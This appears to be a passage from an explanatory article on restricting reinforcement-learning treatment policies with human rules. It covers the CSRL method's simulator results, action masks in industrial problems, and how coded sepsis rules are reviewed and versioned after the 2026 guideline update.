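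CSRL also removes learners that look poor:

```
start one learner for each restriction
for each patient:
    choose the active learner with the highest score
    treat the patient with it, then update the learners with the new data
    if its Q-values have stopped changing much
       and another active learner has a higher average return
       and a less restricted learner is still active:
           remove it
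```

In the experiments, a learner's Q-values counted as settled once the measured change had stayed below 0.05 over 20 successive uses. This test can be wrong, but the last condition is a safeguard because the less restricted learner can still use any policy that obeyed the removed rule. CSRL can never remove the loosest candidate, so "no restriction" stays on the list if it was included.

Mu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, CSRL uses at least one learner whose restriction permits the best policy more often than it uses any learner whose restriction forbids it. The best policy here means the best of those the learners settle on. The proof assumes that every learner settles on a policy, and that every learner allowed to use the best one finds it. If every candidate rule forbids a good treatment and the list has no unrestricted option, CSRL can't discover that treatment.

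### The HIV simulator

One of Mu and colleagues' four tests used a simulator of HIV treatment with four possible actions and six markers of the patient's health. The policy made 200 treatment decisions for each simulated patient. The reward favored reaching and staying in a healthy state and deducted points for treating with drugs.

The researchers took the restrictions from simulated patients, not from clinicians. They created several groups of simulated patients, each responding differently to treatment, computed the best policy for three of the groups, and used those policies as rules for a new group. Each policy gave two restrictions, one allowing only its best action in each state and the other allowing its best two. With the unrestricted option, there were seven candidates.

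The table shows how many simulated patients each method needed to reach 90% and 97% of the highest return observed:

| Method | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|
| CSRL | 288 | 940 |
| Unrestricted learner | 1,600 | 11,000 |
| Earlier selection method, without elimination | 7,875 | Over 15,000 |
| Best restriction, known in advance | 0 | 0 |

CSRL reached the 90% level about five and a half times as fast as the unrestricted learner, although the unrestricted results varied widely. The last row suggests that much of the speed came from another group's policy that may already have suited the new group well, because a restriction that allows only one action per state leaves nothing to learn. Clinicians' rules usually allow several actions, so they would speed up learning less.

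Mu and colleagues also built a version in which every restriction ruled out the best policy. CSRL quickly removed the restrictions and performed well, while the earlier method was slower because it kept using them. In a simulation of students learning algebra, the algorithm learned quickly under the tightest restriction but settled at a much lower return than the best policy, so fast early improvement is not evidence that a rule is right.

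In the algebra simulation, CSRL did better with five candidate restrictions than with 13 when the best one was among the five, and worse when it wasn't. Collecting a rule from every clinician on a large panel could therefore slow learning, but leaving some clinicians out could exclude the best rule.

The main obstacle in medicine is that CSRL learns by treating patients. The 288 patients in the table include those treated by poor learners that CSRL later removed. Hospital records can't directly replace these trials, because CSRL chooses between learners by the returns it observes when it uses them. A hospital would also have to leave out the unrestricted option. Mu and colleagues distinguish their restrictions, which speed up learning, from safety constraints. Clinicians could first agree on a hard limit, such as 1.0 for vasopressors, and let CSRL compare only stricter rules.

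### Human rules in factories and warehouses

Stappert and colleagues tested action masks built from human knowledge on three business problems. They trained the policies in simulators, where data are plentiful, so the results don't show how rules affect errors caused by small samples of patients.

In a car factory's paint shop, the policy had to reorder cars to reduce color changes. Some masks enforced provably best moves, and another enforced a sensible rule of thumb. The policy with all the masks made about half as many color changes as the policy with none when the storage area was largest, but the benefit was almost negligible when it was smallest.

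In an electricity problem, a company could turn off its air conditioning only three times a day and had to keep demand below a limit of 1.24. The mask allowed a shutdown only when forecast demand reached a threshold. The policy never succeeded with no mask or with a threshold of 0.60 or lower, so a loose rule can be as useless as no rule. With perfect forecasts, it succeeded 56% of the time at a threshold of 0.80 and every time at 1.00. At a threshold of 1.20, the success rate fell from 100% with perfect forecasts to 34% with the noisiest ones.

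The inventory problem shows a rule doing harm. A standard rule of thumb is to order enough stock to reach a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to that amount, and another allowed only orders at least that large. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better:

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
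| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks raised costs by 4% to 16% when lost sales were cheap, but the same kinds of mask lowered costs by 2% to 5% when lost sales were expensive. The rule of thumb gets closer to optimal as lost sales become more expensive, so the masks did the most harm where the rule was furthest from the best policy. A clinical rule could likewise help one group of patients and harm another, and an average over both groups could hide the harm.

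### When a guideline changes

A program keeps applying an old rule until someone changes it. The 2026 adult sepsis guideline is the fifth update, and NEJM Clinician gives 2021 as the date of the previous one. It contains 129 statements, 46 of them new. Three of its changes show what a team would need to check:

| Subject | Earlier guidance | 2026 guidance | Coded rule to review |
|---|---|---|---|
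| Blood pressure at age 65 or over | A higher target | An initial range of 60–65 mmHg | Vasopressors required below 65 |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine recommended over other vasopressors | Norepinephrine only suggested over vasopressin or angiotensin II | Norepinephrine must come first |
| Albumin, a protein solution, added to standard fluids | Weakly in favor | Standard fluids alone suggested, with exceptions | Albumin allowed or required |

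Under the old blood pressure rule, the program would require a vasopressor for a 70-year-old at 62 mmHg, even though that pressure now counts as on target. Guideline Central (2026) compares the two versions and marks the norepinephrine change from "recommend" to "suggest" as a downgrade in strength. The panel also now accepts epinephrine as a first choice for patients whose hearts are pumping poorly, so a rule that always requires norepinephrine first would block an acceptable treatment.

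Even a new guideline may be disputed. *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*, a review of trials, argues that the evidence doesn't support using standard fluids alone for everyone with septic shock. A weak suggestion is therefore a poor basis for a hard restriction. The panel's high-certainty recommendation against starch solutions is a much better basis.

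Each coded rule should have a version number, the guideline sentence behind it, the strength of that recommendation, the date the rule took effect and a named clinician responsible for it. The software should store the rule version with every recommendation the policy makes, so that analysts can later tell which actions the policy could have chosen. Before switching versions, the team can run both on the same past patients and ask clinicians to review the patients whose allowed actions differ. For the blood pressure rule, these would be patients aged 65 or over with readings from 60 to just under 65. The team should also review the rules after frequent overrides, cases with no allowed actions or an important new trial, without waiting for the next guideline.

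If the new rule forbids more actions, a hospital can filter the existing policy's choices immediately and retrain the policy later. If the new rule allows more actions, the hospital should retrain the policy first, because the old learning target excluded the newly allowed actions. Recent records may contain few examples of those actions, so the team may have to rely on records from before the old rule took effect.
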